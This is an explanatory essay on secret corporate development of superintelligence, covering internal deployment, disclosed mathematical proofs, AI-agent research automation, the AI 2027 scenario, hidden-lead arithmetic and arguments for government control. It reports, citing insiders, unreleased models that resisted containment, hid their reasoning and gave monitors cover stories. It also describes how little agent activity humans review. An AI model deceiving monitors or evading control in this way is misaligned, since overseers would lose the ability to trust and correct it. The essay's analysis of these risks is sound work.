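# Secret Development of Superintelligence by a Private Company, and Who Should Control It

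## What secret development means and where companies stand now

Secret development of superintelligence is a scenario in which a private company builds an AI system far more capable than any person and hides it from people who have a claim to know. People disagree about who should control such a system. Some would have the elected government take over, and some would leave the company in charge. Others would divide control among the legislature, executive and courts, or hold every developer in the world to the same limits.

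No public evidence yet shows that any company has secretly developed superintelligence. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run AI models that outsiders cannot use, and insiders describe those models as much stronger than the ones on sale. How worrying this is depends partly on the meaning of terms that people use loosely.

### The terms

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, and neither would one that proved theorems better than any living mathematician but was mediocre at law, engineering or running a business.

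A *frontier company* trains the most capable AI systems of its time. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the staff of the company that trained it. It requires no launch or customers, and the term applies whether or not the public ever gets access. An *unreleased model* is one that outsiders cannot use, though they may know it exists.

Unlike most products, AI models can do harm before customers get them, according to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and an employee can misuse it. A model that works as an *agent*, carrying out long tasks on its own, could also pursue goals that nobody intended while it has broad access to the company's computers. If staff have already used the model for months, a test just before launch comes too late to prevent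 these harms.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI systems do the AI research, producing better models that then do better research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, adopts a definition in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. An explosion might not end in superintelligence, because the company could run out of computing power first, and a company might reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion. Speed is what matters for secrecy, because the faster a company's models improve, the sooner outsiders' knowledge of them becomes outdated.

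*State authority* is a government's practical ability to make and enforce rules on its territory, and its recognised right to do so. A government can have one without the other. For example, it might keep every legal power to inspect a data centre but employ nobody who could tell what the machines inside were doing.

### What a company can hide, and from whom

A company can hide that a system exists, what it can do, or what it is used for, and it can disclose one of these while hiding another. For example, it might publicize a model's high scores on published mathematics problems while using the model mostly to write code for its successor or to plan the company's lobbying. Outsiders could not learn this from the scores. Use is probably the hardest of the three to see from outside, because it need not result in a product.

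It also matters who is kept from knowing. Every company keeps things from its rivals, and this is generally accepted. Keeping a model secret from foreign states is defensible too, because hiding its existence or abilities, as METR concedes, gives some protection against theft. Rivals and foreign spies have no claim to know. METR thinks the public does, because the public bears the risk, and argues that a company that imposes risks on people owes them an account of its precautions. METR does not ask companies to publish everything.

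Legislators have a claim to know about a superintelligence project because they cannot write rules for a system they have never heard of. The executive branch has a claim because it enforces those rules. It also runs the armed forces and intelligence services, which might want the system for themselves. The company's own board and staff have a claim too, because if the chief executive tells only a small team about the project, directors cannot veto it and other employees cannot report it.

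Secrecy comes in degrees. Suppose a company finishes a model that can do the work of its entire research staff. The chief executive shows the results to a handful of White House officials, who ask for silence, and Congress hears nothing. The executive branch now knows that the model exists and roughly what it can do, but may not know how the company uses it from day to day. Without that knowledge, Congress can neither hold a hearing nor attach conditions to the money it votes. If asked whether the government knows, the company could truthfully say yes, but that answer would conceal that Congress has not been told, which is what matters most to anyone who thinks elected legislators should have a say.

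### Where matters stand in late 2026

Companies now admit that they have unreleased models but disclose only some information about them. In August 2026, Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result in number theory, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Outsiders learn what these models can do mostly from demonstrations that the companies select, and they know even less about how the models are used. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies publish such information voluntarily and only occasionally, each using its own measures, and that the reports released with a new model cover only that model at the time of its release.

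The fullest inside account is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. It cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than any available to the public, and that both have struggled to make those models safe enough to release. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them.

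According to the same sources, people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use future ones only internally. Some want to stop training new models altogether, while others think researchers can fix the problems. The companies could keep their strongest systems internal and sell outsiders access through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, a summary of the Axios article, adds the researchers' warning that internal testing and use also carry risks.

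Mills also wrote that the internal models have yet to cross the threshold at which AI far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field, which is almost word for word the definition of superintelligence. She cited no named source or test, so the claim is not conclusive. But her article relies on the accounts of alarmed insiders, who have little reason to play down what they have seen.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model is not safe just because outsiders cannot use it, and that Anthropic might accept harm to its own business in order to move more slowly or show restraint. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputed that the unreleased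 models exist or that they are stronger.

Two members of Congress reacted as if they had learned of the warnings from the press. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it indefensible to put off action until the next year. Their statements suggest that any briefings the companies gave Congress had not satisfied these two, though they do not prove that the companies had told Congress nothing.

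Readers cannot check the Axios account, because it gives no test scores for the unreleased models and does not compare them with released ones. The public evidence it cites is a break-in by unreleased models at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and a series of mathematical results.

### What outsiders have verified of the mathematics

Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check an unreleased model's work without access to the model. Much of this checking uses Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Even when a proof passes in Lean, the code may prove a slightly different statement from the one advertised, or the paper written for human readers may not match the code.

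The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with an internal version of Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes their declaration. The checkers ran several independent programs on an inert export of the proof to guard against malicious code in the original files. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had also verified the work on his own computer (*Anthropic researcher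 claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

The Russian-language news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) noted that a few repeat checks were still running on 22 November, and that the library extends the result to one related family of functions, the Dirichlet functions, but not automatically to wider classes. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

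The timing of the proof's release is a small real example of graded secrecy. Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, and the proof came out the next day. Alpöge called the timing "horrible". For most of a week, someone inside the company knew about a historic result and the new shareholders did not, though a mathematician might well hold back a proof for longer than that to check it.

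OpenAI's main result is less settled. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI credited an internal system with a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with the motion developing a singularity in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two different proofs. By 20 November mathematicians were saying that the proof appeared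 correct but that nobody had fully vetted it, according to Gulf News.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 further manuscripts, in 372 groups of results. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the papers to be right or repairable, with some errors that may be serious, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI has published solutions to fewer than one in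 ten. That would still be a remarkable rate for research problems, but a reader who saw only the successes could overestimate how often the model succeeds.

Another claim from OpenAI is a clear example of partial disclosure. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. That is a reasonable motive, but nobody else can check the claim while the proof is withheld.

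All this supports some parts of the Axios account better than others. The Riemann result is very strong evidence that at least one unreleased model is extraordinarily good at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence for the claims about cybersecurity and AI research, and AI research is what matters for an intelligence explosion. Lean can certify that the proof is correct, but not how much of the work the model did. For that, the public has to rely on the people who were there. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but he also described steering the project towards a promising approach. A correct proof also doesn't show how much worse a released model would have done on the same problem.

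### How much of the research AI agents now do

Apollo Research has collected the public figures on that question. It uses *Handoff* to mean a company gradually delegating AI research, review and decisions to its own AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues call the process complete when agents develop their successors without humans directing, executing, reviewing or authorising the work. Nearly all of their figures come from company statements.

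| Measure | Figure | Company | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that AI wrote | over 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic | self-reported |
| Share of AI research and development that AI "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic | self-reported |
| Agent effort per workday of human labour in research | 5.7 workdays (November 2026) | OpenAI | self-reported |
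| Share of agent activity that reaches human safety review | under 0.01% | Anthropic and OpenAI | Apollo's calculation from company reports |

The first two figures describe only Anthropic, and neither shows that humans are no longer involved. Anthropic says AI "leads" a task when agents complete most of it from a high-level request while humans supervise, correct course and approve the output. It also said that Claude does not work fully autonomously on any part of the research the company measured. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, counting them rewards quantity over quality.

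Safety reviewers read almost none of what AI agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI, though other AI systems monitor nearly all of it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week, or at most one in a million. At OpenAI the comparable share is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and Apollo's headline figure of 0.01% is the upper end of that range. The Anthropic numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. They also count only dedicated safety review, so they exclude an engineer reading the code that an agent has just written for her. Apollo's summary omits the second limit and states flatly that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, which makes the situation sound worse than the underlying numbers justify.

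The report's summary also goes further than its body on who makes decisions. The summary cites the 26% figure as evidence that companies increasingly hand off important choices, such as safety assessments, to AI. The body, however, says people still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to train or deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect Handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028, but the companies have an interest in making it sound close.

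None of these figures measures whether AI research has sped up. METR examined this in an independent assessment of Anthropic published in November. As Pistillo and colleagues summarise it, the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and its internal AI systems had probably contributed. A doubling is a large change for any research field, but far less than years of progress in months. The assessment was the most extensive by an outside group to date, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the public version. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway.

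## How a company could reach superintelligence without telling anyone

A company could reach superintelligence in secret by using each model to build the next one and keeping the best ones for itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, explains why a company might do this and why outsiders might not notice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story month by month about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In both accounts, a company could get there through a series of decisions that make business sense, without a plan to deceive the public.

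### From a research model to a hidden lead

The process starts with a model that is good enough to do AI research but may still be weak at other things. OpenBrain's Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. At *research taste*, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, it only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. It still triples the pace of *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in training methods that get more capability out of the same computing power.

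The company then has to choose between selling the model and using it internally. Stix and colleagues expect the income from selling access to seem small compared with the value of automating AI researchers, who are the scarcest and most expensive staff a frontier company has. Selling the model would also let rivals use it for their own research.

AI companies already normally keep models in-house for a while before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It finished Voice Engine, a voice-generating model, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024, after using the early version for safety research. A company developing superintelligence in secret would keep its models in-house with no planned release date. Safe Superintelligence, a company that announced in 2024 that it would make "one product: a safe superintelligence", would presumably never release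 any of the models leading up to it.

Next, the company moves computing power from customers to research. Much of a frontier company's computing is already out of public view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. To free up more chips, the company can give customers a smaller model that is cheaper to run, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. The same machines can serve customers or run internal agents, so the switch itself requires no new building that a satellite could photograph.

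As the agents improve, fewer people need to be involved. In *AI 2027*, each researcher first becomes the manager of a team of AI agents. By June 2027 most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best still supply judgement that the agents lack, and research would run at half speed without any humans. Stix and colleagues point out that a company could give access to such agents to its whole staff, certain teams, or only a handful of leaders. Once agents do the junior work, limiting access to a few leaders would reduce productivity much less than it would today. A company could move its junior researchers to ordinary products, which would look less suspicious than firing them.

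From then on, OpenBrain builds successor models faster than it releases them to the public. The multipliers below show how many times faster OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress than its staff would without AI help.

| Date in the story | Best internal model | Speed of algorithmic progress | Best OpenBrain model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Agent-1 |
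| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | 10 times | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Agent-3-mini |

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. If the company continues, it has superintelligence by December.

The accounts differ most on what the government knows. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department early, because the executive branch is practically the only body that can stop it. Kokotajlo gives a more cynical reason in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*: the President may shut the project down if he first hears about it from a whistleblower, but will regard the whistleblower as a traitor if he is already part of it. In another version of the scenario, the company hides the work from the executive branch too,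 for fear of a government takeover. Stix and colleagues don't commit to either version, though they worry that governments can't see what internal models can do.

They also differ on how much leaks out. Stix and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion driven by better software could produce no visible warning, because it would not need much additional hardware. In *AI 2027*, much more gets out about OpenBrain. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 and keep reporting on the project until August 2027, when American officials catch the last of them. The company itself announces in July 2027 that it has built a system with general human-level ability, and in October someone leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. The public therefore learns roughly what is going on, but months late. British officials know even less, because OpenBrain promised to share its models with them before deployment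 but counts only external releases as deployment.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in story form, so it can show that the steps fit together but is not evidence that they will happen. Its authors described everything after 2026 as much less grounded than what came before. Three months after publication, they pushed back by a year and a half their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coder, which the story places in March 2027.

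### Why a company would keep quiet

Stix and colleagues stress competition most as a motive for secrecy. If the first company to reach human-level AI gains a lead that nobody can close, it has good reason not to help its rivals, and news of a breakthrough could make them spend more and cut corners. Kokotajlo once thought this was a good argument against openness, but he changed his mind because he expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not they hear of a breakthrough.

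Fear of theft is a better reason for secrecy. Whoever steals a model that does AI research can use it to speed up their own research. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. But the risk of theft is a stronger reason to guard the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, than to hide what the model can do. Kokotajlo expects Chinese intelligence to learn about any such project regardless of what the American public knows. He compares it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union found out about that programme even though it was kept secret from Congress.

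The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding. An AI company might likewise fear that legislators would stop or slow its work after a public panic about jobs or catastrophe, or that the government would nationalise it. This motive for secrecy should worry outsiders most, because the company would be hiding the project from the people entitled to stop it.

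Finally, a company may sincerely believe that a model is too dangerous to release. This worry is behind the debate that Mills reported at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the safety motive and the competitive motive lead to the same decision. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 both because it is dangerous and because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. An outsider who saw only the announcement could not tell which reason mattered more, and the executives might not be sure themselves.

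At present, companies also have strong reasons to be open. Investors like growing numbers of users, and good researchers want to work somewhere well known. Anthropic has been more open than the scenario predicts. It promised in May 2026 to publish details of how AI tools speed up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and in June it released some internal figures. It also argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder, wanted lawmakers to hear about self-improving AI before the subject became urgent, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But none of this obliges the company to stay open. A company whose agents do most of its research would have less need to recruit, and its leaders may value openness less once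 they believe they are close to winning.

### Who would pay for it

A company that withholds its best product gives up the income from it, so a secret project needs another source of money. Nobody knows how much it would need. Naive extrapolation from training costs puts the cost of an intelligence explosion anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, a range too wide to be much of an estimate. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $12 billion, and $10 billion to $100 billion is a reasonable working guess.

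Private companies and investors have funded single projects with costs in the lower half of that guess. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost about $21 billion in today's money. Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell spent about $54 billion on the Gorgon gas project in Australia, using their own resources and private debt, and several telecommunications companies have built global networks for more than $50 billion each. But the backers of a tunnel know what they are paying for, while a secret AI project would have to raise a similar sum from people who could not inspect it, or from a very small group who could.

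AI companies are in a better position to do this than the comparison suggests. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June 2026. At that valuation, $10 billion is about 1% of the company and $100 billion about 10%. Investors already value these companies more for their future models than for their current sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment covers most of what these companies spend, even though their revenue has been roughly tripling each year.

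The company could also keep earning money by selling older or smaller models, as OpenBrain does, or by selling specialised systems to industries such as quantitative finance, where a little extra intelligence is worth a lot. It could even compete in those industries itself. The government could also fund the company, but then at least some officials would know about the project.

Holding back its best models still costs a company revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues' model illustrates. Normally, better models bring in more money, which buys more chips and data, which in turn produce better models. Secrecy weakens that loop. A company would therefore lose the least if it began holding models back late, when it had already raised the money and built the data centres and needed only a few more months.

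### How far ahead the hidden model could get

A few months of secrecy could matter. Suppose capability ordinarily doubles every *d* months, AI help multiplies the speed of progress by *s*, and the company holds back *m* months of work. In that time it makes *ms* months' worth of ordinary progress, or *ms/d* doublings, so the hidden model is 2^(*ms/d*) times as capable as the public one.

Four months is a fair starting value for *d*. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the time horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. For *m*, Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a capability three to nine months after it first appears internally.

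| Months held back | No speed-up (*s* = 1) | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

If the public's best model can do tasks that take a person two hours, a gap of 8 means the hidden one can do tasks that take 16 hours, or two working days. It doesn't mean the hidden model is eight times as intelligent or profitable, and no number in the table marks the arrival of superintelligence. The larger numbers are also sensitive to the doubling time. With the older estimate of seven months, the 64 falls to about 11.

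Stix and colleagues give a similar example for algorithmic efficiency, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year and assume that an AI system triples this rate to ninefold, so that a year's progress takes six months. This only doubles the speed of progress (*s* = 2), because a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row. A company that moved three times as fast would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year and make a year's progress in four months.

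The table suggests that progress can be smooth inside the company and still look sudden from outside. This answers the objection that progress has been gradual, while a secret intelligence explosion seems to require a sudden jump. If the company releases a model every six months, each release is 2.8 times better than the last at the ordinary pace and 64 times better at four times that pace, even though the company's own staff see only steady improvement. The objection still partly holds if the speed-up itself builds slowly, because outsiders could then see the improvements between releases growing and work out what was happening.

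Competition is a more serious problem for the scenario. The gap that matters to the public is between the hidden model and the best model anyone has released. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. If a rival three months behind releases everything it builds, the effective *m* is about three, however long OpenBrain keeps its own work secret. Some companies may prefer to stay slightly behind because copying is much cheaper than inventing. If cheap models can do most of what customers want, the most capable one earns less extra money, and investors have less reason to fund it in secret.

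None of this rules the scenario out. Investors have put enormous sums into AI despite the competition. Competition also protects the public only as long as some company near the front keeps selling its best models. Several companies could have intelligence explosions at about the same time, and if they all kept their best models internal, the public would have no rival's release to compare them with.

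### How much AI speeds up AI research

The result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured directly. The available figures measure slightly different things, and the largest come from the measures furthest removed from actual progress. Cunningham and colleagues report company figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the *system card*, or technical report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

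Cunningham and colleagues think these magnitudes are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. The figures are all self-reported, and they measure how much more a person gets done rather than how much faster models improve. These differ because research involves a lot of waiting for experiments. If half of a project's time is spent waiting and AI makes the other half four times faster, the project takes five-eighths as long, an overall speed-up of only 1.6 times.

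Even *AI 2027*, which is not a sceptical document, includes large effects of this kind. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. The scenario's multipliers also cover only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers cannot speed up much. When OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times faster than normal, its models improve only about five times faster overall. By the same reasoning, the fourfold speed-up from Agent-3 would make *s* about 2.5, and reaching *s* = 4 would require algorithms to improve about seven times faster than normal.

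The closest thing to a direct measurement of *s* is METR's finding that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled. The baseline period for that comparison overlaps with the period used to estimate the four-month doubling time. If AI assistance caused the whole change, *s* would be about 2, and six hidden months would give a gap of about 8. But METR said only that AI had *probably contributed*, so *s* could be well below 2. Using a newer, shorter doubling time in the formula without also lowering *s* would count AI's contribution twice.

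Anthropic expects the effect to grow. *When AI builds itself*, the company's June 2026 account of these trends, claims that handing work to AI is already speeding up development, but that no system can yet design its successor unaided and that such a system is not inevitable. Clark told Axios that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. Anthropic knows more about its research than outsiders do, but it was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and reports of accelerating progress help the share price.

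### Whether the speed-up would feed itself

A constant *s* of 2 would make the hidden lead larger, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. For that, each improvement in the models has to speed up the next one by enough to keep the process accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and researchers from METR and several universities, work out how strong this feedback must be. They multiply three quantities together:

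- how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort produces
- how much research effort a more capable model adds
- how much more capable better algorithms make the next model

If the product is greater than one, progress accelerates even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. If it is less than one, each gain leads to a smaller one, and the effect dies out.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their estimates, acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since coding agents launched has been about 9%, or three-fifths of the threshold. Each gain therefore leads to another roughly 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original gain.

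This is probably the best quantitative reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is already under way in secret, but it isn't a strong one. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the threshold rests on estimates of algorithmic progress that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out its passing the threshold soon. The companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the agents' share.

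*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model. It derives a reproduction number for AI improvements, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above one, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. In the paper's simplest model, higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing this number, so a company could move very quickly without an intelligence explosion. At very high speeds, the time needed to complete a development cycle limits progress. As the remaining problems get harder, the number can fall back below one.

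*AI 2027* accepts the old objection that AI research will hit diminishing returns, but its scenario still reaches superintelligence because a great deal of progress can happen first. It describes AI speeding up research a hundredfold, so that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every few days instead of every year. It projects perhaps five to ten such halvings, over weeks or months, before progress hits a limit. Ten halvings would cut the cost about a thousandfold, so even a brief intelligence explosion could leave the company that owns the AI far ahead.

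It is less clear whether that would amount to superintelligence. Agents may speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. If a training process consists of two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and it falls no further until someone improves the other stage. The models' abilities could be uneven too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Computers can check whether a change makes a program run faster much more quickly than they can check whether a diplomatic strategy is wise. A company could end up with a hidden system that is far better than any human at AI research but still unimpressive at politics or running a business. That system would fall short of superintelligence, though it might be the one best able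 to build it.

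## The case for control by the elected government

Supporters of government control argue that a company that built superintelligence in secret would have power over people who never chose its leaders and could not dismiss them. Officials also make mistakes and abuse power, but voters can remove them, and their successors can reverse what they did. The usual pressures on a company are weaker. Customers can stop buying, but this has little effect on a company that no longer sells its best system. Shareholders may be able to replace the chief executive, but they vote in proportion to their holdings and have no obligation to the public.

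The other argument is based on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within its territory. A system that could break into military networks or design new weapons would be a kind of force, even if its owner had never used it. The government could then enforce the law against the company only if the company let it. Even if the company's leaders were good, the public would depend on them and their successors staying that way.

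### How much control its supporters want

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes the democratic argument about today's AI. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, Angelo (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants defence companies to set limits beyond those of elected leaders wants a "corporatocracy". He would apply this whoever is president. His example is Google, which in 2018 left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Luckey thinks such refusals could give executives more power over foreign policy than the President has. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

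Ben Thompson and Noah Smith, who both write widely read newsletters, made the argument about force in March 2026. Thompson started by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, as AI executives often do themselves. He argued that if a private company had built the bomb and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every reason to destroy the company. Smith agreed that a nation state has to keep its monopoly on force, and asked why the government doesn't regulate AI like a weapon if it is one. Thompson's point is largely a prediction about how states behave. It is probably right, but it doesn't show that the state would use the system better than the company would.

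At about the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than either of them. He called for a public debate on whether elected governments or private companies should have more power over advanced AI. He wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Altman raised the prospect of nationalisation but settled on closer partnership. OpenAI had just signed a contract with the Pentagon, so deference to the government suited its business, though Altman could lose his company to a real government project.

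The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that partnership might have to replace ordinary contracts. The Pentagon's current position amounts to letting companies make AI while the government decides how to use it. The article considers this defensible for particular military uses under civilian oversight. But once AI also runs much of civil life and one company's small lead could become permanent, a government that is only a customer and occasional regulator would have too little say.

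Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would start its own superintelligence project by the end of the decade. He thought no start-up could keep such work secure. He suggested that the government might work with the AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and would not necessarily buy them.

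In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examine how such a project could work. Their company, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including researchers at AI companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. American agencies do not spy on American companies, so China's government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does. A former researcher told them that company staff were not allowed to talk to the government.

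Readers can't check much of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report. Harris and Harris acknowledge that government control would not fix everything, since a national project built with today's components would have Chinese-made parts in its data centres, and the system might be impossible for anyone to control. They leave open whether the state should nationalise the companies or hire them as contractors.

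They do insist on a chain of command, like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. This is a strange model, because the President of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, although officers can refuse an illegal order.

These supporters disagree partly because they worry about different things. Luckey worries about who decides how the military uses a product, and contracts and laws can settle that while the company stays private. Harris and Harris worry about theft and loss of control during development, so they think the government must be inside the laboratory long before a product exists.

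### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government tried to make an AI company give up control over how the military used its models. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). The two sides did not dispute most of the facts in it.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used special models called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which weapons kill without a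 human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the models.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

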